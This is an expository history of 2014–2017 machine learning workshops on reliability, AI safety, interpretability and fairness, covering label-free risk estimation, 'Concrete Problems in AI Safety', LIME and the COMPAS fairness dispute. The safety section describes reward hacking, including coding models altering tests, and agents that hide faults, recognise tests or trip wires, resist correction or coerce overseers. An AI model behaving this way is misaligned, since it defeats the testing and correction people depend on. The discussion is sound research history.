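Monitoring usually requires labels, the correct answers to compare with the system's own, but labels are often scarce just when conditions have changed. Two of the organizers, Steinhardt and Liang, proposed a way to estimate a system's error without labels in *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure* (2016). Liang's slides later presented the idea as a specification for narrow tasks. The paper is the most direct answer to the workshop's question about awareness. It appeared in the NIPS proceedings that year but is not among the talks in the Barcelona program.

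An older method relies on *covariate shift*, the assumption that the inputs change while the right answer for any given input stays the same. The developer reweights the labeled examples to match the new conditions. In the fog example, each foggy photograph would count 0.5/0.05 = 10 times and each clear one about 0.53 times. With 1,000 labeled photographs, the 50 foggy ones would carry half of the total weight. If only one had been foggy, it would carry half of the weight by itself, so reweighting works only for modest changes.

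Steinhardt and Liang assumed that each input splits into three parts, or *views*, that are independent of each other once the correct label is known, but they did not need the new data to resemble the old. The system makes a prediction from each view, and how often the predictions agree gives information about their accuracy.

A simple case shows why this works. Suppose there are two possible labels, and three predictors with unknown accuracies *a*₁, *a*₂ and *a*₃ make independent errors, equally often on both labels. Two predictors agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

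P(1 and 2 agree) = *a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂).

Writing *c* = 2*a* − 1 for each predictor turns this into

2 P(1 and 2 agree) − 1 = *c*₁*c*₂.

Suppose that on unlabeled data the first and second predictors agree 74% of the time, the first and third 66%, and the second and third 62%. Then *c*₁*c*₂ = 0.48, *c*₁*c*₃ = 0.32 and *c*₂*c*₃ = 0.24. Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives *c*₁² = 0.64, so *c*₁ = 0.8 and the first predictor is right 90% of the time. The same method, which needs no labels, gives accuracies of 80% and 70% for the other two. Two predictors would not be enough, because they give only one equation for two unknown accuracies.

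The equations also fit *c*₁ = −0.8, which would mean the first predictor is right only 10% of the time. If the meanings of the labels 0 and 1 were swapped, no one could detect it from unlabeled data. The method therefore assumes the predictions still agree with the correct labels on average.

Researchers had used agreement in this way since the 1970s, but mostly to count right and wrong answers. Steinhardt and Liang extended it to measures that also take confidence into account. *Log loss*, for example, is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the system gave to the correct answer. A system that gave the correct answer a probability of 49% has a loss of 0.71, and one that gave it 1% has a loss of 4.6, though both may count as one mistake. Describing all the predictions a system could make would take infinitely many numbers, so Steinhardt and Liang used only equations between averages, a technique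 economists call the *method of moments*. The number of unlabeled examples required grows with the number of possible labels, roughly as its cube in practice, but does not depend on the size of the model.

To test the method, they made images of handwritten digits by taking every third pixel from each of three pictures of the same digit, so that the three views were independent. They trained a model on 10,000 of these images, then changed the brightness of the test images by increasing amounts. Using 10,000 unlabeled test images, the method accurately estimated the model's loss at every level of distortion. They also used the estimates to retrain the model without new labels. The retrained model did worse than the original at low distortion, but at high distortion it did much better and came close to a model trained on labeled images from the new conditions.

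The experiment is good evidence that the method works when its main assumption holds, because the authors built the data to satisfy it. They called this assumption the most restrictive part of their framework. Three cameras that fail in the same fog may give the same wrong answer every time, and the calculation above would then give each an accuracy of 100%. The paper allows for some kinds of dependence, such as different ways of writing the digit 4, but leaves open how to handle views that are only partly independent.

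### Forgetting a catastrophe

A learning agent can also cause a shift in its own data. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, a paper at the Barcelona workshop by Zachary Lipton and four coauthors, is about agents that combine Q-learning with a neural network. Such an agent learns from accidents to avoid them. Accidents then become rare in the experience it trains on, the network gradually loses what it learned from them, and the agent has another accident. The title refers to Sisyphus, who in Greek myth has to push a boulder up a hill forever because it always rolls back down.

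The paper's remedy is a second model that estimates F(*s*), the probability that state *s* will lead to a catastrophe within a fixed number of steps. The agent subtracts a penalty for this "fear" from the Q-learning target, which becomes

*r* + γ max Q(*s*′, *a*′) − λF(*s*′),

where λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose *r* = 1, γ = 0.9 and λ = 10. A shortcut along a cliff leads to a state worth 5 with F = 0.6, so its target is 1 + 4.5 − 6 = −0.5. A longer path leads to a state worth 4 with F = 0.01, for a target of 1 + 3.6 − 0.1 = 4.5. The agent takes the longer path even if its network has forgotten what lies below the cliff.

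The fear model learns only from catastrophes that have already happened, so it can prevent repeats but not the first accident. This limitation is acceptable in a simulator but much less so in a hospital.

### Concrete Problems in AI Safety

In June 2016, the month of the first workshop, Steinhardt and five colleagues from Google Brain, OpenAI and Berkeley published the agenda that did most to connect these topics, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). The paper defines an *accident* as unintended and harmful behavior that results from poor design of a real-world AI system. The designer had an objective in mind, perhaps only informally, and the system did something harmful instead. The definition excludes deliberate misuse.

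The paper sorts accidents by where the design went wrong. The designer may have written down the wrong objective, may know the right one but be unable to evaluate it often enough, or may have the right objective but a system that learns badly. The paper derives five problems from these three sources of error and illustrates them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

1. *Negative side effects.* The robot knocks over a vase because that is the fastest way across the room. Its designer could penalize broken vases, but could not list everything else it should leave alone. A general penalty for changing the environment would make the robot resist changes by other people too. A better baseline is what would have happened if the robot had done nothing, although "doing nothing" is hard to define for a robot that is carrying a heavy box.
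2. *Reward hacking.* If the robot earns its reward for not seeing any mess, it may switch off its cameras. If its reward depends on how much bleach it uses, which normally goes with clean floors, it may pour the bleach down the drain. The paper cites an experiment in which an evolutionary program had to design a circuit that kept time, and produced a radio that picked up regular signals from a nearby computer.
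3. *Scalable oversight.* The robot should throw away candy wrappers but keep a stray cellphone for its owner. People could tell it which is which, but they cannot check every item. The authors suggest training agents that receive a reward on only a small share of their attempts, for example 10%, and have to learn which cheaper signals predict it.
4. *Safe exploration.* The robot should try out ways of mopping, but it should not try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. Engineers can program a helicopter to climb whenever it gets too close to the ground, because they know that danger in advance. They cannot list every way in which a program that runs a power grid might fail.
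5. *Distributional shift.* Cleaning methods that the robot learned in an office might be dangerous in a factory, and a robot that has never met a pet might try to wash one with soap. The authors wanted systems that perform well in new conditions or at least know when they are performing badly. They mention speech recognition programs that are highly confident in their wrong transcriptions of noisy recordings.

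Several of the suggested remedies come with counterexamples. One remedy penalizes an agent for its *empowerment*, a measure of how much information its choices carry about what happens next. A button that cuts off electricity to a million homes counts as only one bit of empowerment, because it offers a single choice between two outcomes. The penalty could even encourage a robot to break a vase, since doing so removes its power to break the vase later.

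"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" calls safe exploration arguably the most studied of its five problems, and that year's NIPS main track included a paper on robots that explore without entering situations they cannot leave. Side effects and reward hacking had received less attention. For each problem, "Concrete Problems" proposes experiments that a research group could start immediately, such as a block-moving task in rooms full of vases placed differently each time.

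### The case for and against avoiding extreme scenarios

Much public discussion of accidents had been about superintelligent agents with the wrong objective. Amodei and colleagues thought that a productive discussion did not need such scenarios, which could make it speculative and imprecise. They preferred to describe the risk through practical problems with existing methods, and expected those problems to become more important as systems became more capable. They considered the work of MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute more philosophical than their own and less concerned with modern machine learning.

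Critics can object that this framing omits what is distinctive about highly capable systems. The cleaning robot in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" makes mistakes that its designers can see and fix, and according to the paper, such faults may do little harm in simple systems before someone corrects them. An agent that anticipates correction, like the one in "Corrigibility", has a reason to hide its faults, which would make testing less informative. If a fault shows up in one test in ten, 50 independent tests will expose it with a probability of 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or about 99.5%. But even 5,000 tests may not expose a fault if the system recognizes tests and behaves well in them.

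The paper makes this point only briefly. One suggestion is a *trip wire*, a weakness that designers deliberately leave in the system so that an alarm sounds if the agent exploits it. The paper adds that a sufficiently capable agent might recognize the trip wire and do less obvious harm elsewhere. It also notes that an agent whose reward depends on a person might have an incentive to coerce or hurt that person. It describes the shutdown problem as interesting in its own right but does not include resistance to correction among its five problems.

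In defense of the paper, nobody could run experiments on superintelligent agents in 2016, and the causes it identified persist in more capable agents. If a weak agent can exploit a reward, so can a strong one. The disagreement is about which remedies would still work on stronger systems. A better way to learn what people want from limited feedback may well do so, but a trip wire works only as long as the agent fails to notice it. The objection is therefore strongest against using success on weak systems as evidence of safety, and much weaker against studying the problems.

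Others have criticized the paper for being too far from present-day systems. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matches three of the five problems to real-world cases and looks for what such frameworks do not adequately address. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) compares the 2016 list with a 2022 list by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, whose four headings are robustness, monitoring, alignment and the safety of the wider systems in which people use AI. Robustness and monitoring had been headings in Steinhardt's first call for papers.

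These reliability problems remained unsolved in 2025 and 2026, though many now concern language models. Programs that write code sometimes engage in reward hacking, passing a test by altering it or by writing code that works only for that test. Oversight has become harder as AI systems take on work that a person would need hours or days to check. Researchers reported in 2025 that some language models can often distinguish tests from real use, so the worry about trip wires now applies to existing systems.

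## Interpretability workshops at ICML and NIPS, 2016–2017

At the 2015 NIPS symposium, the speakers disagreed about whether people need to understand how a machine learning system reaches its outputs. According to Krakovna, LeCun thought the main advantage of interpretability was robustness. He expected better transfer learning (applying what a system has learned to a new task) to provide robustness without making systems less effective. He also doubted that supposedly transparent models, such as decision trees, are always transparent. Percy Liang argued researchers have to explain to the rest of the world what their systems are doing. Cynthia Dwork said the field needed a clearer definition of interpretability before drawing any conclusions.

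LeCun and Liang were partly talking about different benefits. For example, a robust loan program could be right about nearly every applicant without giving rejected applicants a reason they could challenge.

### Four meetings and the asthma case

| Meeting | Organizers | Speakers and panelists |
|---|---|---|
| Human Interpretability in Machine Learning, ICML, June 23, 2016 | Been Kim, Dmitry Malioutov, Kush Varshney | Susan Athey, Rich Caruana, Jacob Feldman, Percy Liang, Hanna Wallach |
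| Interpretable Machine Learning for Complex Systems, NIPS, December 9, 2016 | Andrew Gordon Wilson, Been Kim, William Herlands | Honglak Lee, Finale Doshi-Velez, Rich Caruana, Maya Gupta, Jonathan Pillow, Saleema Amershi |
| Human Interpretability in Machine Learning, ICML, August 10, 2017 | Kim, Malioutov, Varshney, Adrian Weller | Panel: Tony Jebara, Bernhard Schölkopf, Kim, Varshney |
| Interpretable Machine Learning, NIPS symposium, December 7, 2017 | Wilson, Jason Yosinski, Patrice Simard, Caruana, Herlands | Debate: Yann LeCun, Simard, Caruana. Panel: Wallach, Kiri Wagstaff, Suchi Saria, Bolei Zhou, Zachary Lipton. Talks included one by Victoria Krakovna |

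The *Proceedings of the 2016 ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning* (2016) contain 24 papers, and the *Proceedings of the 2017 ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning* (2017) contain nine. The definition of interpretability was still an open question at the second workshop. ICML's *Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning (WHI)* lists "quantifying and axiomatizing interpretability" first among its topics.

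Researchers at these meetings repeatedly cited a 1990s project that built models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. One model learned the rule that patients with asthma were at lower risk. Nautilus explains that the pattern in the data was real, because the hospital sent pneumonia patients with asthma to intensive care, where they did very well. If doctors had used the model to decide who needed intensive care, those patients would have lost the treatment that kept them alive. Caruana and his colleagues pointed out that the project's neural networks had surely learned the same pattern, but nobody could see it in them.

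Caruana presented a remedy in Barcelona, the *generalized additive model*. It calculates a risk score as a sum,

*f*₁(age) + *f*₂(blood pressure) + *f*₃(asthma) + …,

in which each term depends on one feature, or occasionally on two. A doctor can look at each term as a graph, notice that asthma lowers the score, and remove that term. In his abstract for NIPS, Caruana reported that such models matched the accuracy of the best unintelligible methods, even on hospital data with thousands of attributes. Gupta's talk was about a different way to use human knowledge, which is to build it in before training. A model of house prices, for example, can be required never to lower its estimate when a house gets bigger and everything else stays the same.

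### What people want from interpretability

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, a paper for the first ICML workshop, complained that researchers often called their models interpretable without saying what they meant. He first sorted the reasons people give for wanting interpretability:

- *Trust.* If trust means confidence that a model is accurate, ordinary testing can provide it. If it means being comfortable handing over control, people also need to know which cases the model gets wrong, and whether a human would have got them right.
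- *Causality.* Researchers hope that a model's associations will suggest causes that they can test by experiment.
- *Transferability.* A model may have to work in new conditions, including conditions that its own use creates, as in the asthma case.
- *Informativeness.* A doctor may learn more from a diagnosis if the program also shows her similar cases.
- *Fair and ethical decisions.* People want to check for discrimination and to contest decisions about themselves.

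Lipton argued that these demands all arise when the objective a model optimizes differs from what people care about in practice. The value alignment papers started from the same mismatch, but proposed that the machine learn a better objective. Interpretability would instead let people see where the objective falls short.

He then sorted the properties that are supposed to make a model interpretable into two groups, transparency and post-hoc explanations. *Transparency* means understanding how the model works, and it has three levels. A model is *simulatable* if a person can work through a whole prediction in a reasonable time, and *decomposable* if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. *Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training method, for example whether it provably converges to a single solution. *Post-hoc explanations* give information about a trained model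 without necessarily revealing how it works. They can be sentences, pictures, similar examples, or descriptions of what affects the model's output near one input.

Even a simple parameter can be misleading. Lipton noted that a model may associate vaccination with higher or lower flu risk depending on which other features it includes. Suppose that flu infects 10% of vaccinated old people and 15% of unvaccinated old people, compared with 2% of vaccinated young people and 3% of unvaccinated young people. If 90% of vaccinated people are old but only 10% of unvaccinated people are, the overall rates are 9.2% for the vaccinated and 4.2% for the unvaccinated. A model that omits age would make the vaccine look harmful.

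Lipton concluded that linear models, which add up weighted features, are not always more interpretable than deep neural networks. He also warned that a post-hoc explanation may be plausible but wrong, especially if designers optimize explanations to satisfy people. Humans also give misleading explanations, he wrote, for instance when a college attributes discriminatory admissions decisions to "leadership".

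### Three ways to test an explanation

Lipton distinguished the meanings of interpretability but didn't provide a way to measure them. Doshi-Velez and Kim addressed that problem in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017). Doshi-Velez had presented an early version in Barcelona, where she compared asking for "interpretability" to asking for "good predictions", a reasonable request that researchers have to make specific.

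Doshi-Velez and Kim define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in understandable terms to a human. They argue that not every system needs it. A machine that sorts mail by postal code doesn't, because its errors do little harm and engineers have studied the problem thoroughly. A system needs interpretability when the formal problem leaves out something that matters, which they call *incompleteness*. For example, a clinical program may aim to lower cholesterol without considering whether patients will keep taking the medicine. Incompleteness differs from uncertainty that can be quantified, such as a radar system's uncertainty about a missile's position, because a program cannot calculate error bars for a consideration its designers left out.

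The paper describes three kinds of evaluation:

1. *Application-grounded* evaluation tests explanations on real users doing the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses. The doctors' performance should be compared with how well they do when other people provide the explanations.
2. *Human-grounded* evaluation uses simpler tasks and usually lay volunteers. They might predict a model's output from an explanation, or say what would have to change for the output to be different.
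3. *Functionally grounded* evaluation uses no people. A researcher picks a measurable stand-in for interpretability, such as the depth of a decision tree, and shows that a new method scores better on it.

The third kind is the cheapest, but its results are only as reliable as the stand-in, so Doshi-Velez and Kim considered it most appropriate after experiments with people had validated the stand-in.

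### A linear model against a decision tree

Suppose a hospital has two models of pneumonia risk. One is a linear model with nonzero weights for 300 of 10,000 recorded features, which makes it *sparse*. The other is a decision tree with 15 yes-or-no questions, and it uses at most four of them for any one patient.

The tree is much easier to simulate. A doctor can follow four answers in seconds, while 300 multiplications at five seconds each would take 25 minutes. If a typical patient has only 20 of the 300 features, the calculation takes less than two minutes, though the model is the same size. Lipton distinguished the size of a model from the work needed for one prediction.

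Neither model is clearly more decomposable. Each weight in the linear model belongs to a named feature, but its sign can depend on the other features, as with the flu vaccine. Each question in the tree is in plain English, but the lower ones apply only to patients who gave certain answers higher up. The linear model is more algorithmically transparent, since its training usually leads to a single solution. Programs usually build trees one question at a time, and a few different patient records can change the first question and everything below it.

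The three evaluations might not agree either. A functionally grounded test could count parts, 300 weights against 15 questions, but these are different units. In a human-grounded test, volunteers would probably predict the tree's output more accurately than the linear model's. An application-grounded test might have doctors look for dangerous mistakes. The linear model has a weight for asthma, and a doctor who looks it up will see that it has the wrong sign. The small tree may have no question about asthma. It could still underestimate the risk to asthma patients, but nothing in the tree would alert the doctor.

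The tree is therefore easier to follow, and the linear model may be easier to check. Lipton's terms show why the question "which is more interpretable?" has no single answer. Doshi-Velez and Kim's approach goes further by specifying which experiment the hospital should run, but the experiment takes many hours of doctors' time. Their longer-term proposal, a large table of how well each method works on each real task, would need such an experiment for every entry.

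### How LIME explains a prediction

Neither of these models is as hard to read as a neural network. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, presented a method for explaining the predictions of any classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. The method, called LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), appeared at KDD, a data mining conference outside the main four. It explains one prediction at a time:

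1. LIME divides the input into parts that people recognize, such as the words of a message or patches of an image.
2. It makes thousands of altered copies, each with some of the parts removed at random.
3. It runs the classifier on every copy and records the output.
4. It gives each copy *z* a weight π(*z*) = exp(−*D*²/σ²), where *D* is the distance from the original and σ sets the size of the neighborhood. Copies that resemble the original count for more.
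5. It fits a simple linear model *g* to the outputs *f*(*z*), using at most, say, ten parts, so as to make Σ π(*z*) [*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*)]² small.
6. It shows the user the chosen parts and their weights.

For example, a classifier might give a message a 0.90 probability of being about atheism if it contains only the words "Posting" and "doubt", 0.85 with "Posting" alone, 0.30 with "doubt" alone and 0.25 with neither. The linear model 0.25 + 0.60 × Posting + 0.05 × doubt fits all four cases exactly. The classifier is relying almost entirely on "Posting", which is unrelated to atheism.

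Ribeiro and colleagues found a real case of this in a classifier trained to separate newsgroup messages about atheism from ones about Christianity. It was right 94% of the time on test data, but only 57% of the time on a new collection of websites. LIME showed that it relied on words from message headers, including "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training messages, almost all of them about atheism. A version trained without many of these words was right 89% of the time on the test data and 69% of the time on the websites. Choosing by test score would have meant picking the worse classifier, but volunteers with no training in machine learning were good at picking the better one from explanations.

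In another experiment, the team deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Ten of the students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible clue. After seeing LIME's explanations, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

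These experiments are good evidence that LIME can expose bad reasons that people easily recognize. They are weaker evidence about faults that are harder to recognize. Snow is an obviously bad reason for calling an animal a wolf, but it takes medical knowledge to see what is wrong with the asthma rule.

LIME's linear model can also misrepresent the classifier. Suppose either of two words is enough for a prediction of 0.9, and the prediction with neither is 0.1. If all four versions of the message count equally, the best linear fit is 0.3 + 0.4 for each word present. A user would conclude that deleting one word from a message with both lowers the prediction by 0.4, when it makes no difference. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that no faithful linear explanation may exist for such a classifier, and suggested telling users how well the explanation fits.

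The choice of parts also limits what the method can explain. If a classifier labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tone, no patch of the image can explain the label, since the tone covers the whole image. An explanation that is accurate for one message may not apply to the next, so the team added a procedure that selects a few examples whose explanations cover as many important features as possible.

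### The 2017 debate

At the 2017 symposium, LeCun, Simard and Caruana took part in a debate on whether machine learning needs interpretability. LeCun argued that it does not, according to *now andy hear one* (2018), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog. The fullest description of the arguments there is in a reader's comment. According to the comment, LeCun said that testing matters most in the end, as with medicines such as aspirin, which doctors prescribed for decades before anyone knew how it worked. Caruana used the asthma case to argue that people can find some faults in testing only if they can interpret the results. LeCun conceded only that testers have to be careful.

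A trial could miss the asthma problem. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 pneumonia patients have asthma, and that under ordinary care 2 patients with asthma and 90 others die. When doctors follow the model, 10 patients with asthma and 72 others die. The model looks like a success because total deaths fall from 92 to 82, but deaths among patients with asthma increase fivefold. A careful tester would compare the groups separately, which supports LeCun's view, but she has to know which groups to compare. An interpretable model can suggest them before anyone dies.

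The blogger thought the answer depends on how easily and safely new data can be collected. A program that plays Go can generate as many games as it needs, so nobody has to understand it, but in medicine patients can die in the course of collecting new data. The asthma case suggests that the data also have to come from the conditions in which people will use the model, because more records from the same hospital would only have confirmed the misleading pattern.

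### Who met at these events

Medicine was the best represented of the neighboring fields. Caruana spoke about health care, and the symposium's proceedings, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), include papers on health insurance claims and on doctors who reject a model's advice. Fairness researchers also took part. One of the volume's 25 papers is about improving fairness by having models pass difficult cases to a person, and another, on auditing black-box models, later appeared at the first AIES conference.

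Law came up mainly as a reason for the research. The 2016 ICML workshop included a paper on the "right to explanation" in new European rules. Lipton cites it, as do Doshi-Velez and Kim. But the invited speakers were mostly computer scientists, with a few from economics, psychology and neuroscience. Lawyers had their own symposium at NIPS the day before the 2016 workshop there.

The interpretability workshops had limited contact with long-term safety. Weller helped organize both the 2017 ICML workshop and the Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild series, and Lipton contributed papers to both the interpretability and the reliability workshops. Doshi-Velez and Kim cite "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". But the reliability and interpretability workshops met on the same day in New York and again in Barcelona, so attendees had to split their time. None of the 25 titles in the 2017 volume refers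 to long-term safety.

The clearest link to AI safety was Krakovna's talk at the 2017 symposium. In her report for the Future of Life Institute, she explained that if an agent should be indifferent to being switched off, its designers would want to know whether it represents the off switch internally and uses that representation in its decisions. They could also look for representations of irreversible states, such as "broken". She proposed defining interpretability, for safety purposes, as understanding that helps ensure a system is safe. This definition has the specific purpose that Lipton had asked for, but it doesn't cover the needs of a rejected loan applicant, who needs an explanation even if the system is safe.

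### Interpretability after 2017

Safety researchers in 2025 and 2026 do much of what Krakovna described, now with language models. They look inside a model for representations of concepts such as deception or being tested, and suppress or strengthen them to see how its behavior changes. Some also monitor the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. That reasoning is easy to read but, as Lipton pointed out about post-hoc explanations, it may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

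Researchers have not settled on a definition of interpretability. In *Interpretable machine learning* (2019), Murdoch, Singh and colleagues still found considerable confusion, and proposed judging an interpretation by the model's accuracy, how faithfully the interpretation describes the model, and its relevance to a particular audience. A survey with a similar title, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), says that authors use "explainability" and "interpretability" so inconsistently that even specialists struggle to follow the literature. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) recommends that authors state which notion of interpretability they mean, as Lipton had asked five years earlier.

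The dispute has also become more philosophical. *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (2025) cites Lipton's paper as an example of the view that people construct interpretations to serve their own purposes, rather than discovering something that exists independently in the model. A useful construction is not enough for a safety researcher looking for a representation of deception, because the search can reassure her only if it reveals what the model is actually doing.

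## Fairness and accountability: the FAT/ML workshops, 2014–2017

Fairness researchers already had their own workshop series when the interpretability workshops began. Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning (FAT/ML) first met at NIPS in December 2014, a month before the AAAI workshop in Austin. It dealt with programs that help decide who gets a loan, a job or bail.

### From Montréal to Halifax

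Moritz Hardt of IBM and Solon Barocas of Princeton University held the first workshop in Montréal on December 12, 2014. Their announcement, NeurIPS's *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, took up a White House report on big data from earlier that year, which had warned that automated decisions could discriminate unintentionally and called for more technical expertise to prevent this. Hardt and Barocas asked how to define fairness formally, how to remove discriminatory biases while keeping accuracy high, how to test whether an existing program complies with a policy, and whether a classifier stays accurate once the public knows which signals it relies on. If a lender reveals that it favors people with several credit cards, for example, applicants can get more cards without becoming more likely to repay.

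The fullest account of the day is *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014), a post on the mathbabe blog by Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who was writing a book on the subject. When she started in 2011, she knew of nobody else studying these questions. In Montréal she met people from law, computer science and policy who were also working on them.

Michael Tschantz described an experiment he had run with Anupam Datta. They set up fresh browsers as imaginary users who differed only in gender, and Google showed the "men" far more advertisements for coaching for jobs paying over $200,000. The experiment could not show whether Google or the advertiser was responsible. O'Neil also wondered how long such a finding stays true, since Google constantly changes its system.

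Sorelle Friedler explained that deleting race from a hiring model may achieve little, because the model can use postal codes as a substitute if it still has them. She and two colleagues had worked out how to tell when enough information has been removed to prevent this. They also proposed ranking people within their own group and using only the rank, so that a woman who scores higher than 90% of the women counts as equal to a man who scores higher than 90% of the men. O'Neil pointed out that this is essentially affirmative action, which she supported.

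Ed Felten and Joshua Kroll proposed encrypted records that would prove a program had applied the same rule to everyone. These records could reveal that a court had applied its rule selectively, but not that the rule itself was unfair.

The second workshop met at ICML in Lille on July 11, 2015, with seven organizers, including Friedler, Kroll and Hanna Wallach of Microsoft Research. The call for papers in Podatkovje's *cfp. Workshop on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning* (2015) asked for four anonymous pages and allowed authors to publish the work elsewhere. ICML's schedule lists talks by Nick Diakopoulos on accountability in journalism and by Salvatore Ruggieri and Toshihiro Kamishima, who worked on discrimination in data mining. Zubin Jelveh and Michael Luca presented a paper on predictive policing.

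In 2016 the series left the main AI conferences. It met in New York on November 18, alongside two events on data transparency (Princeton CITP, *The workshop on Data and Algorithmic Transparency*). The program posted on the blog Nuit Blanche (2016) lists 14 talks on papers, nine posters, and a speech by Carmelyn Malalis, head of New York City's human rights commission, on enforcing human rights law. According to the blog, a paper that claimed to detect criminality from photographs of faces appeared online the same day, and other researchers were already listing its flaws.

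The fourth workshop met in August 2017 in Halifax, Canada, alongside the data mining conference KDD. In *The Authority of “Fair” in Machine Learning*, a paper for KDD, Skirpan and Gorelick (2017) argued that the field should define fairness normatively and involve a broader community in deciding what is fair. The FAT/ML organizers had also addressed people outside research in their *Principles for Accountable Algorithms and a Social Impact Statement for Algorithms*, asking developers and product managers to report, explain or justify their systems' decisions. The five principles are responsibility, explainability, accuracy, auditability and fairness.

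No attendance figures for the four workshops are at hand, but the successor conference, FAT*, expected more than 450 people in February 2018.

### The dispute over COMPAS

In May 2016 the news organization ProPublica published an investigation of COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. Courts used such scores in decisions about bail, parole and sometimes sentencing. In *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016) compared the scores of more than 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with whether they reoffended over the next two years. COMPAS's overall accuracy was similar for white defendants (59%) and Black defendants (63%).

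COMPAS's mistakes differed by race. Among defendants who were not arrested again, it had rated 44.9% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23.5% of white defendants. White defendants who reoffended were more likely than Black defendants who reoffended to have received a low score. ProPublica concluded that the program was biased against Black people.

Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, disagreed, as did Anthony Flores and two coauthors in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, who called ProPublica's statistics faulty. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the parties were using different definitions of fairness:

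- *Calibration*, which Flores and his coauthors checked, means that a given score implies the same chance of reoffending in every group. If 60% of Black defendants with a score of 7 reoffend, so should 60% of white defendants with a score of 7.
- *Predictive parity*, which Northpointe checked, applies the same idea to everyone above a cutoff. Of the people whom the program labels high risk, the same share should reoffend in each group. This share is the *positive predictive value* (PPV).
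- *Equal error rates*, which ProPublica checked, start from what people did. Among those who do not reoffend, the program should wrongly flag the same share of each group (the *false positive rate*, FPR). Among those who do, it should miss the same share (the *false negative rate*, FNR).

Calibration and predictive parity are similar but not identical. Suppose that in both groups, 60% of people with a medium-high score and 90% of people with a very high score reoffend, and that both scores are labeled "high risk". If the people labeled high risk in one group are split equally between the two scores, 75% of them will reoffend. If 80% of those in the other group have the lower score, 66% will. The scores are calibrated, but they lack predictive parity because people labeled high risk reoffend at different rates in the two groups.

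In Chouldechova's analysis, COMPAS was approximately calibrated and satisfied predictive parity at ProPublica's cutoff and at higher ones. Some critics had said that ProPublica's cutoff was too low, but COMPAS's error rates were unequal at every cutoff.

### The impossibility results

Chouldechova also proved that no program could have satisfied both Northpointe and ProPublica on these data. Let *p* be the *base rate*, the share of a group that reoffends. A program that misses a fraction FNR of the reoffenders correctly flags a fraction *p*(1 − FNR) of the whole group. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the share of people who do not reoffend, 1 − *p*, gives

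FPR = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR).

For example, a program could have a positive predictive value (PPV) of 0.8 and a false negative rate (FNR) of 0.2 in each of two groups of 1,000 people, with base rates of 0.5 and 0.2.

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged (80% of them) | 400 | 160 |
| Wrongly flagged (one for every four correct) | 100 | 40 |
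| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 100/500 = 0.20 | 40/800 = 0.05 |

People in the first group who do not reoffend are four times as likely to get a high-risk label as their counterparts in the second, although the label is equally reliable in both groups and the program misses the same share of reoffenders in each.

A designer can equalize the false positive rates only by giving up equal false negative rates or equal PPV. If the program lowers the first group's false positive rate to 0.05 and keeps its PPV at 0.8, then by the identity it must miss 80% of that group's reoffenders, compared with 20% in the other group. If its false positive and false negative rates are instead 0.2 in both groups, it correctly flags 160 people in the second group and wrongly flags another 160. A high-risk label is then right 80% of the time for the first group and 50% of the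 time for the second.

In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Given these rates, any program that met Northpointe's standard of equal positive predictive value and missed the same share of reoffenders in both groups would have had a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. ProPublica found a ratio of 1.9, so much of the disparity follows from the difference in reoffending rates.

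Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) reached a similar result for probability scores without a cutoff in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They set three conditions: scores are calibrated in each group, people who reoffend have the same average score in both groups, and so do people who don't. All three can hold only if the program predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

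The reason takes a few lines of algebra. Let *x* be the average score of the people in a group who do not reoffend, and *y* the average score of those who do. Calibration makes the average score of the whole group equal to its base rate, so

(1 − *p*)*x* + *py* = *p*, which gives *x* = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] (1 − *y*).

Balance requires *x* and *y* to be the same in both groups. But if the groups have different values of *p*, the equation can hold for both only when *y* = 1 and *x* = 0, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a program can come close to meeting all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The result doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so it applies equally to a judge who estimates risk without a computer.

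Both papers were posters at the 2016 FAT/ML workshop. Neither settles who was right about COMPAS. Kleinberg and colleagues declined to recommend one definition over another, and Chouldechova wrote that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. The theorems do show that engineers cannot end the argument by writing a program that satisfies everybody.

### What the score is for, and what it measures

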